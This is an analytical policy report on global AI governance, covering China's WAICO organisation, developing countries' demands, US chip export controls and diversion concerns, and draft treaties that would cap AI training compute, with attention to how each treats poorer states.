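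Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The total later reached 38, according to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) on the Russian business news site Klerk.ru. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November.

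The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the organisation's purpose as promoting cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists wider access to AI technologies and services among the objectives, alongside safe and ethical AI. According to Klerk.ru, WAICO will also help members exchange technology, coordinate national strategies, and run joint research and education projects.

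These plans are more specific about access than about safety, but even for access they give no budget or amount of computing power. The Chinese and Russian accounts mention no cap on training, no inspections, and no obligations that members must meet before receiving help. A permanent organisation could add safety rules later more easily than a conference that may meet only once more. But its founders joined on the current terms, and those that want to build large models would have reason to resist stricter ones.

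President Xi Jinping called WAICO a response to the global South, according to *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) from KBC, Kenya's public broadcaster. He also warned governments against stretching the idea of national security, a warning The Business Times interprets as a rebuttal of American policy. China particularly objects to American export controls on advanced chips.

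The United States leads a rival group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI infrastructure and rare earths. At its meeting in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at that meeting and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. A government can evidently accept offers from both sides, which makes it harder for either side to demand anything in return.

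### New Delhi and the Council of Europe

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the fourth in a series that began in Britain with a meeting on safety. GNI, an internet rights coalition, and CCG, a research centre in Delhi, describe the summit's focus as democratisation, inclusivity and access. The United States, China and more than eighty other countries and organisations endorsed the final declaration. The declaration introduced a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which encourages cooperation on affordable access to basic AI resources. The charter is voluntary, as are the promises leading AI companies made at the summit to share data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages.

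The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, contains binding duties. Countries outside Europe can join it, but developing countries get no lighter duties or later deadlines. Article 1 lets governments adjust their measures to the severity and likelihood of harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so duties can vary with the risk an AI system poses, whatever the country's income. Article 25 encourages parties to help other states follow the convention and join it, but promises no money.

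This is weak evidence that developing countries would accept a uniform limit on frontier AI, because the convention does not cap training, excludes activities that protect national security, and gives each party some choice over how to deal with private companies. The Global Digital Justice Forum named the convention as one of the frameworks the Dialogue should build on, even though it has no special treatment for developing countries.

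### What developing countries ask for

At Geneva, the Group of 77 called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It asked governments to make capacity-building a permanent part of international cooperation and to fund it voluntarily. It also wanted the Dialogue to lead to practical help and UN bodies to coordinate their work. The group agreed that safety and human oversight are important, but said such principles "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that every country can apply them.

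That condition does little harm while the principles are voluntary. If the same wording went into a binding limit, a government could blame a shortage of aid for not complying, as developing countries can under the ozone treaty. This might be a fair excuse for failing to inspect data centres, because inspectors need training and equipment. It would be a poor excuse for allowing a training run above the limit, since a government needs much less help to refuse permission for one.

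The South Centre, an intergovernmental research body of developing countries, is particularly concerned about dependence. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warns that these countries may come to rely on foreign AI systems, including some trained on their own national data. The South Centre wants a governance framework that shares AI's benefits and is not made by a few large economies. UNCTAD's 2025 report on technology and innovation found that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, and proposed a shared international computing facility.

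Civil society groups from the South ask for stricter limits on AI than their governments do. The Global Digital Justice Forum wants to make common but differentiated responsibilities a basic norm of AI governance and to use public money for a network of research centres modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. But it calls for binding standards, a precautionary approach to AI development, and moratoria on high-risk systems as well. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asks governments to agree on "AI red lines" that define unacceptable applications and practices.

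The two coalitions blame the current situation mainly on American and Chinese companies, which hold over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity according to the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). Their red lines mostly concern uses of AI that violate human rights, so they may not support a cap on training compute. They also don't specify what differentiated responsibilities would mean under such a cap. The cap would still apply to every country if the principle meant that rich countries pay more, but not if it allowed poorer countries to exceed the cap.

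### Four kinds of developing country

Cai and Guan argue that the global South is too varied to act as a single bloc. They sort its countries into four types by their capabilities, such as computing power and skilled workers, and by what their governments want from AI governance:

| Type | Examples | Main priority |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Most African Union members | Using AI for development |
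| Rule-balancing | The ASEAN countries of South-East Asia | Adopting outside rules on safety and compliance |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates | Technological and regulatory independence |
| External-embedding | Pacific and Caribbean island states | Working through regional and global bodies |

They expect these countries to cooperate on particular subjects, such as affordable computing and data in local languages, without forming a third power beside the United States and China.

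The differences matter a great deal for a training limit. Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6% of the American number, and a frontier training run needs an exceptionally large one, so most African governments would give up little by accepting the limit. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have the money and energy to build very large data centres, so they could attract companies trying to avoid it. Delaying the limit for all developing countries would do little for AI in Malawi but could lead frontier developers to move to the Gulf.

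Cai and Guan recommend "phased governance pathways" for countries with little capacity. More time to write laws and train officials would suit these countries, but they mostly don't need a grace period for the training limit itself.

### Could governments give access away too early?

The UN and Shanghai tracks offer developing countries help without binding limits, whereas the ozone and nuclear treaties combined the two. At Geneva, Guterres called for "locked-in access" for developing countries, according to Tanner and colleagues. Access that nobody can withdraw would give recipients more security but less reason to accept a limit later.

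Suppose a government values AI access at 10 units, and joining a training limit would cost it 4 in lost data-centre investment and in inspections. It would benefit from other countries' restraint whether it joined or not, so that benefit does not affect its choice. The table shows what happens if it receives 7 of the 10 units before negotiations begin:

| | All access depends on joining | 7 units already given | 7 units already given, with a lower cost of joining |
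|---|---|---|---|
| Access still to be gained by joining | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Cost of joining | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Net gain from joining | 6 | −1 | 1 |

In the second case the government stays out, even though it would have joined if all the access had been conditional. Early access may still be worthwhile, as the last column shows, if it includes help that makes compliance easier, such as training inspectors. The 3 remaining units may then be enough for the government to join.

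The existing tracks have probably given away far less than 7 units out of 10. They have mostly produced voluntary promises, and promised access that no one has yet funded can still become part of a bargain. A country with no prospect of hosting frontier training gives up almost nothing by joining, so even a small offer may be enough for most of the development-first group. The Gulf states would need a larger offer, but they most want advanced chips, which neither the UN resolutions nor the known terms of WAICO promise.

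Some kinds of access are harder to take back than others. Chatham House describes many countries as choosing between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese models, which anyone can download. An American company can cut off a customer that uses its model over the internet, but a Chinese developer can't recall a model that a ministry has already copied. Skills learned in training courses can't be taken back either, but a supplier can stop renting out computing power or supplying new chips. A supplier keeps more influence over a country when more of the country's access comes from services the supplier can stop.

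Competition between suppliers weakens this influence. The United States could press Taiwan over its weapons programme in 1977 because it controlled the fuel for Taiwan's reactors. If either the United States or China made access to its AI conditional on a training limit today, some governments could turn to the other, so the condition would work well only if both imposed it. The Business Times reports that the two countries announced an AI dialogue in September 2026, which gives them a channel for discussing this, but their rivalry gives each a reason to offer better terms than the other.

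Governments also resist giving up benefits they already have. When Brazil, South Korea and China agreed to forgo special treatment at the World Trade Organization, they gave up only future benefits. Developing countries complain that export controls break the promises of access in the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties. They would probably make the same complaint if a later AI agreement put conditions on access they had come to regard as theirs.

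### The case for giving access first

Supporters of early access can answer that a limit needs governments that can enforce it. An official who has never evaluated an AI model or inspected a data centre cannot easily tell whether a company has exceeded a compute threshold. At Geneva, Costa Rica suggested a basic level of compatibility between national rules by 2027. Chatham House says this could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and common ways to report incidents. None of these would restrain a developer, but a global limit would need most of them, and governments could develop them before the United States and China agree on anything else.

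Early access may also build trust, because countries that have received real help with AI may be more willing to believe that a limit is not meant to keep them behind. The biological weapons talks offer some support for this. The promise of a cooperation mechanism helped revive work on verification, although cooperation then took up much of the time. In AI diplomacy, access is even further ahead of limits, because no binding limit is under discussion in either track.

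Whether help for developing countries weakens collective limits depends largely on which kind comes first. Cai and Guan want these countries to be able to evaluate models, regulate what governments buy, build datasets and use computing power. The first two abilities mainly strengthen regulators, while large amounts of computing power could bring a country closer to frontier training. In nuclear assistance, help with fuel likewise carried more risk than help with medicine. Donors could therefore provide regulatory training and modest computing power freely, and reserve access to the most advanced chips and models for a later agreement. Several expert proposals for AI treaties would tie access to binding duties in this way.

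Developing countries might reasonably distrust an offer divided like that. The Group of 77 asked for help with regulatory authorities, but also for universities, research centres and technology transfer. If the free part were mostly training for officials to enforce rules, it would resemble the patent-law workshops that rich countries count as technology transfer at the WTO, and would do little to persuade anyone that a limit also served the recipients' interests.

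## United States chip export rules: limits by country group

The United States already sets different limits on AI computing for different countries, through its own export law rather than a treaty. It can do this because the most advanced AI chips depend on American technology, and its rules cover such chips even when foreign factories make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales to China in October 2022 and to more countries a year later. In January 2025 it sorted every country into one of three groups. Most developing countries faced tighter limits than rich American allies, whereas special treatment would have given them looser ones.

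### Who was in which group

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the last week of the Biden administration. It put 18 partners in the most favoured group: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain, Norway and ten members of the European Union. Companies from these places could generally buy the most advanced chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on without permission. BIS said it chose places that had measures against diversion (the unauthorised transfer of chips to another buyer or country) and where firms would use AI in ways that served shared security interests. It gave no figures for either criterion.

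The closed group consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo. Officials would normally refuse licence applications for exports to these places. China was the main target, but the embargo list also includes Afghanistan, Haiti, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

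All other countries fell into a middle group with caps on how many chips they could import. This group included India, Brazil, Kenya, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, as well as Singapore, Israel and 17 members of the European Union. The partners were all rich, but some rich countries, such as Singapore, were in the middle group.

### The caps and the ways around them

BIS measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The table converts the middle group's limits into H100s. Its last column assumes that the chips work together for 100 days at 40% of full speed.

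| | Limit in TPP | H100s, roughly | Training compute in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Whole country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Whole country, after security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| One approved company in one country, by 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP |

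A university in Kenya could have bought 1,000 H100s in a year under the small-order exception. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the seller had to notify BIS. Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards the country's cap. BIS could double the cap if the country's government promised to protect the chips in line with American security interests.

A company could get far more chips by becoming a "validated end user". To qualify, it had to pass a detailed review, disclose its business with governments and armed forces in the closed group, and accept security requirements for its data centres. Its chips did not count towards the national cap, and several such companies could operate in one country. By 2027 a single approved company could have held more than six times as many chips as the default cap allowed its whole country. BIS set these company limits about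 12 months behind what it expected the most advanced models to need. The rule would have made the middle group wait longer to reach each level of computing power, unlike the ozone treaty, which gave developing countries more time than rich ones before they had to accept limits.

Under the rule, companies from partner countries that used the worldwide version of this approval could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the partner group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

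The national cap of 50,000 advanced chips was the same for India, with 1.4 billion people, as for Bahrain, with fewer than two million. Most African countries were far below the cap, so it mattered mainly to India, Malaysia and the Gulf states.

These limits applied to owning chips, not training models, so a middle-group country within its cap could still have trained a model well above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, as the table shows. The rule required licences for exporting the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models, but it did not restrict open-weight models and let people anywhere use American models over the internet.

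### Objections and withdrawal

American technology companies objected first that they would lose sales. Nvidia called the rule misguided, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that it would push middle-group countries towards Chinese suppliers. The European Commission objected that the rule treated members of the EU's single market differently, since a company could buy chips freely in Germany but not in Poland.

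On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests at the time from industry and from American partners and allies. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two matching reasons, the burden on companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries reduced to "second-tier status". Because BIS never enforced the caps, nobody can measure how they would have affected AI development or the loyalties of the countries under them.

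### What replaced the caps

The Trump administration preferred to promote exports and make separate deals. In May 2025, Trump visited the Gulf and announced a plan for a very large AI data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In July he ordered a programme to sell American chips, models and software abroad as complete packages. In November the Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, provided they met security and reporting conditions.

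The administration also relaxed its policy towards China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200. Under the rule, a seller can ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. More powerful chips remain under much tighter restrictions.

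Withdrawing the Diffusion Rule without formally repealing it left some exporters unsure whether an older licence requirement still applied. The older rule required licences for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, and the Diffusion Rule had moved part of that requirement into its own framework. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed the requirement still applied only in June 2026, more than a year after the withdrawal.

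In November 2026 BIS repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the small-order exception and the scheme for approved data centres, and added two controls. The broader one applies worldwide to data centres that rent a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop such companies from getting around existing restrictions by using computers in third countries. Suppliers need a licence if they know that these customers together will have access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

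The other new control requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. By contrast, Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that the Emirates have had favourable terms since July 2026. Officials normally approve licences for them, and sales involving only approved companies need no licence.

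| | Under the Diffusion Rule, never enforced | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Japan | No cap | No licence based on country |
| India, Kenya | Capped | No licence based on country |
| United Arab Emirates | Capped | Licence normally granted, not needed for approved companies |
| Malaysia, Brazil | Capped | Licence decided case by case |
| China | Licences normally refused | Some chips case by case, the most advanced still restricted |

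India and Kenya therefore have easier access than the Diffusion Rule offered, while Brazil and Malaysia again face restrictions that Germany does not.

The November rule also treats companies in the same country differently. An American company can bring advanced chips into Malaysia without the new licence if the shipments are reported, but a Malaysian company needs the licence. CORSIA, the aviation scheme, avoided this kind of distortion by applying the same duty to every airline on a route. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* quotes Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, who expects the rule to affect telecoms firms, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips. Renting chips from an American cloud company would be easier but would increase the dependence on foreign suppliers that many developing countries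 want to avoid.

### Chips reaching China through third countries

American officials justify the controls on third countries mainly by pointing to diversion. In January 2025 BIS cited credible public reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy restricted chips. Hendrichs told CNA that most reported cases of diverted chips or computing power over the past two years had passed through Southeast Asia. That may partly reflect where investigators and journalists have looked.

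The scale of chip smuggling is very uncertain. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, almost three times the Diffusion Rule's cap for a single country.

Trade figures can exaggerate chip diversion. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1% of the chips were used there, according to 2025 statistics in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said most chips sold through the country go straight to buyers elsewhere without entering it. The gap shows how hard it is to trace chips through sales records, but it doesn't show that they went to China. Singapore has investigated several companies, including Megaspeed,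 a cloud company accused of diverting Nvidia chips. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

Chinese companies could get much of this computing power without smuggling, by renting time on chips in Malaysia. Their demand helped fund Southeast Asia's data centre boom, and Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. Some of these arrangements may still have broken American rules, because BIS now reads the older controls as covering data centres that mainly served Chinese customers. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable.

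This is the most direct evidence so far of what might happen if a limit on AI training exempted some countries. The chips went to places with good electricity and internet connections, ready investors and few restrictions, not to the poorest states. A limit that applied only to training by local companies would miss much of the problem, because the customer can be in another country. But these cases concern companies avoiding a restriction aimed at China, which has large AI developers and a strong reason to find more chips. If a limit also bound China, and China enforced it, fewer such customers would be looking for a way around it.

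### Do country groups drive states to other suppliers?

Smith's warning about Chinese suppliers is plausible, and China's government used the November rule politically. Its foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised to respond, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*.

There is much less evidence of countries switching to Chinese chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using 3,000 chips from Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and her office withdrew the remarks a day later. BIS had just warned companies worldwide about the legal risks of using Huawei's AI chips. The episode suggests that Malaysia saw Huawei as a possible supplier but did not want to risk its supply of American chips. That choice may change if Chinese chips improve and become more plentiful.

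In November 2026 the affected governments tried to keep their access to American chips. Singapore's ministries said they were exploring "trusted access" for local companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. Malaysia's trade minister told data centre operators to comply. These statements came within days of the announcement, so they are weak evidence of where either country will buy its chips in five years.

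### Does conditional access change behaviour?

G42 is the best example of a changed decision. In October 2023 the United States extended its licence requirements to more countries, including the Emirates. That December G42's chief executive said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 four months later, and by the end of 2025 G42 had permission to buy tens of thousands of advanced chips. Access to American technology probably drove the change, given the sequence of events and the executive's explanation.

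Governments have adjusted too. In July 2025, after reports that Washington planned to restrict chip sales to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship advanced American AI chips. By November 2026 it was planning to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. Wong has offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips, and the two governments had already cooperated on an inspection at Megaspeed in June 2025. Singapore also had its own reason to act, because its economy depends on a reputation for enforcing the law.

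Access to chips has produced more concrete changes than any other inducement in AI diplomacy. The voluntary funds and declarations of the United Nations and Shanghai tracks have not required any. In exchange for chips, these states and companies gave up business with China or privacy about their chips. But none agreed to limit the size of the models they train, and the Gulf deals were meant to help the recipients build more. Some draft AI treaties would go further by denying chips to states that refuse to join, which would test whether governments will accept a training limit in return for access.

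Conditions work best when a government knows what it will get for meeting them. The Diffusion Rule specified that security assurances could double a country's cap, and it published the limits for approved companies. Under the November rule, officials weigh how effective a country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with American enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. They don't state how much cooperation would release Malaysia or Brazil from the licence requirement. The rule also threatens import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, so the penalty is clearer than the reward.

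A single supplier state can also change its terms whenever its politics change. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group at least agree on their export rules together, whereas the United States alone moved Brazil from a planned cap to no licence requirement and then to a licence requirement in less than two years. The United States also wants to sell chips, and its January 2026 rule opened some sales to the country the controls were meant to restrain. A government deciding whether to give up something permanent in return for chips would have to consider how long the offer was likely to last.

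## Draft treaties to limit AI: how they treat states without frontier developers

American export rules have allowed some countries access to advanced chips in return for security promises, but no recipient has had to limit the size of the models it trains. Several researchers have drafted treaties that would impose such a limit. Two drafts written as full legal texts give developing countries no exemption and no extra time to comply. They differ considerably in what they offer a country that has no frontier developer and may never have one.

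### The same limit for every party

The more detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies the dangers of AI much smarter than people. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting work towards such AI until somebody knows how to control it, which could take decades. They think the halt has to cover every country because one such system, built anywhere, could kill everyone.

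The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance permission, and smaller runs need none. Developers may keep using models they trained before the agreement, but may add at most 10^23 FLOP of further training to them.

Any connected or co-located group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared site open to inspectors. The limit applies per group, not per country. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a good but realistic speed, they would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so chips outside the monitored sites would be of little use for a banned training run.

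Article V gives each party 120 days to find its larger chip clusters, list them and bring them into declared sites. Each party must then update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A poor state gets the same deadlines as the United States. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues consider a staged timetable, with sites of more than 100,000 chips declared in the first 10 days and those of more than 10,000 in the next 30. That would give later deadlines to states with only small clusters, without classifying any country as developing. But it would also give governments more time to hide chips.

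Article VII requires continuous checks on how operators use the chips in declared sites. If inspectors cannot be confident that a site is obeying the rules, its operator must switch the chips off. The rules can vary by site, depending on how likely it is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. A military data centre, for example, might admit foreign inspectors less often and rely more on automatic monitoring. This flexibility mostly helps states with large armed forces and intelligence agencies, and the commentary acknowledges that these differences could make the agreement look unfair.

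None of the fifteen articles varies a party's duties by its level of development. The nearest thing to a concession is that members of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, pay the regular budget of the body that coordinates inspections, so other parties pay nothing towards it. But every party needs a national agency to enforce a ban on research that would make AI more capable, and the articles provide no fund to help poorer states set up that agency.

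### Chips for members only

The main incentive to join is the right to own advanced chips. Under Article VI, the coordinating body would normally approve sales of AI chips between parties and refuse sales to anyone else. A state that stayed out would lose suppliers, as under the ozone treaty's trade bans.

Parties would also need authorisation to sell non-members any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, including the processors in most modern phones and computers. Non-members could still rent monitored AI chips inside member states, although the commentary suggests ending this access too if necessary. As a last resort, Article XII allows cyberattacks or military strikes on a state that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it has joined. A party that leaves must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its larger clusters.

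Scher and colleagues describe continued access to chips as a positive incentive. India and Kenya would be keeping something they already have, since the United States currently has no country-based licence requirement for advanced chips sold to either. The offer would be worth more to Malaysia or Brazil, which the American rule of November 2026 placed under a licence requirement. It would be worth least to a country that can't afford the chips or the electricity to run them. The paper also mentions security and access to AI infrastructure as benefits for members, but the articles do not specify how much infrastructure anyone would receive.

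### Equal limits, unequal control

Suppose a Kenyan university with 16 H100s wants to train a Swahili language model using 10^23 FLOP, which would take about 73 days. It would have to give the coordinating body access to all its code and data, and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would have to be at the site and agree in writing before training could start. An American company would need the same two signatures, but its own government would control one of them.

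The United States and China would also hold vetoes over changes to the limits and over surprise inspections, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. Other parties could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them. Developing countries already complain that exporters wrote the rules on nuclear and chemical trade without them, and under this draft they would have a similar complaint about AI.

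Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as reflecting where power lies. They argue that no agreement could work without these two countries, and that a small council can change a limit quickly when the technology changes. The Council may also admit more members. The need for speed is a good reason to let a small group make urgent changes, but the head of the coordinating body could already make those alone for 30 days. It is a weaker reason to let two governments make permanent amendments for everyone.

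### A ban that also covers users

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the same limit of 10^24 FLOP and would require governments to regulate systems above 10^21 FLOP. But it would ban the "possession and use" of AI systems above the limit as well as their development.

For a country that imports all its AI, this is the most important difference between the two drafts. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A health ministry that had downloaded it would have to delete it under Miotti's treaty but could keep running it under the other draft. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, so Miotti's rule would take useful tools from countries that had no part in making them.

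His treaty gives those countries more say in return. All parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, and would negotiate the creation of an international agency that could later adjust them. Each party would also have to be able to detect and stop dangerous AI development, and would have to test its emergency plans regularly. These duties are light for a country with no large data centres, but they still require trained officials, and the treaty includes no commitment to train them.

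Article VII, the clause on sharing benefits, is a single sentence in which each party agrees to "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to spread the benefits of safe AI around the world. It specifies no sum, date or recipient. The nuclear treaty's Article IV is also vague about help, but it at least recognises a right to peaceful technology. Miotti's articles on the limit and its enforcement also don't deny chips to states that stay out, so a government that didn't already fear advanced AI would have little reason to join.

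### Certificates, audits and a narrow core

Other proposals would regulate large training runs instead of banning them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several, including a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others to certify whole countries. An international AI organisation would check whether a state enforces common standards. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

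A country without AI companies could qualify by passing the right laws, and would then gain access to a large market. But a government with few regulators could fail to qualify even if it fully accepted the standards. A provisional certificate would be a reasonable remedy in a country with too few chips for a large training run, but risky in one that was building large data centres, because companies could train models there while the certificate was provisional.

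Scholefield and colleagues propose their own treaty, under which developers of models above a threshold would have to pass audits. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold and could order a pause if they judged a model too dangerous. The authors list existing institutes in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, and count five Chinese bodies that do similar work. Most developing countries would therefore have no part in setting the threshold. The review mentions that regional institutes could support states that can't run their own, which would give those states expertise and perhaps some influence.

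The review names benefit-sharing and trade as the most promising incentives for joining, but the provisions it recommends include neither. Under those provisions, a state without frontier developers would take on the burden of supervision with no specified return apart from lower risk, which it would enjoy even if it stayed out.

In July 2026, ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, suggested combining a narrow set of binding rules above a threshold with access to AI in a single bargain. Narrow rules would leave most countries with few new duties. Negotiating access at the same time would avoid granting it before any country had accepted a limit. The bargain's effect would depend on whether it specified what access countries would get, and whether members could withdraw that access from a state that broke the rules.

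### Which countries could reach the limit

In Scholefield and colleagues' review, the thresholds for special rules range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Trager and others use 10^24, and PauseAI, a campaign group, uses 10^25. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10^23 FLOP, and would ban training any model above 2.5 × 10^25.

The table converts these limits into numbers of H100 chips, assuming a 100-day run at the speed used in the 16-chip example. The prices are 2025 prices for the chips alone.

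| Training compute | Rule in at least one proposal | H100s needed | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | Regulation begins | 1, for 12 days | $31,000 |
| 10^22 FLOP | Inspectors must approve | 1 or 2 | under $65,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | Joint laboratory only | 12 | $0.4 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban | 120 | $4 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | Regulation begins | 1,200 | $37 million |
| 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Ban, even for the joint laboratory | 2,900 | $90 million |

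A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would restrict most poor states very little. Few organisations in Malawi or Chad are likely to spend $4 million on chips to train one model, and their governments would have few large clusters to declare. A country's duties would grow only with its industry, as they do under the chemical weapons treaty's thresholds for factories.

But the 10^24 FLOP limit is low enough to affect many organisations outside the richest countries. A university group in Brazil or a start-up in India could raise $4 million. The 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia's withdrawn plan could have crossed the limit in about eight days, even at half the speed of H100s. The monitoring rules would affect more organisations, because even a bank or hospital with 17 H100s in one building would have to declare them.

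A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 would leave nearly all of these users unaffected. Scher and colleagues chose a lower one because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods let developers do more with the same number of operations. The burden on middle-income countries therefore depends heavily on how cautious the limit is. An exemption would remove that burden, but it would matter only to countries able to exceed the limit, which is where it would be most dangerous.

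### The objection that a cap freezes the ranking

Even if a government in India or Brazil accepted everything above, it could object that the limit comes too late to be fair. American and Chinese companies trained their best models before it existed. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, those companies could keep using and selling these models, while a newcomer could not train equally capable ones. Inspectors could test a company's new models, but other parties would gain no access to them unless the owner agreed. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar cut-off, recognising as nuclear-weapon states only those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

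The ban on research would make catching up harder. The paper uses an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP could in four years match one that takes 8 × 10^25 today, so a poorer country could catch up with today's leaders without exceeding the cap. But a treaty can't open this route to latecomers alone. The same progress would let anyone build dangerous systems below the cap, which is why the draft forbids the research behind it.

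Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a pact between the NATO countries and China, with some weaker states outside. He suggests that a member might withdraw if, for example, a state outside the pact acquired enough chips for a run at the permitted limit, which would bring it roughly level with the leaders. He recommends a notice period of four months, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build, so that members have "enough time to stay ahead". Members would have good reason to worry, because nothing would oblige the outsider to stop at the limit. To the outsider, though, the pact would seem to treat its progress as an emergency, which gives the objection more force.

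The strongest reply is that the gap may grow faster without a limit. The leading companies have far more chips and money, and a cap would stop them from using these to train larger models. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. A frozen gap may therefore be better for a poorer country than the gap it would otherwise face in ten years. But this argument has little force for a country such as India, which might expect to close the gap by itself.

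The effects of raising a limit matter as much as the limit itself. Finke suggests a fixed period of restraint, after which an organisation set up at the start would specify when AI development could safely continue. The cap could then rise in steps. Countries that already had data centres and experienced engineers would be ready first and would regain their lead. Bilge instead proposes a joint laboratory where states would develop the most capable systems together. It would help poorer members only if its rules gave them a share of what it produced.

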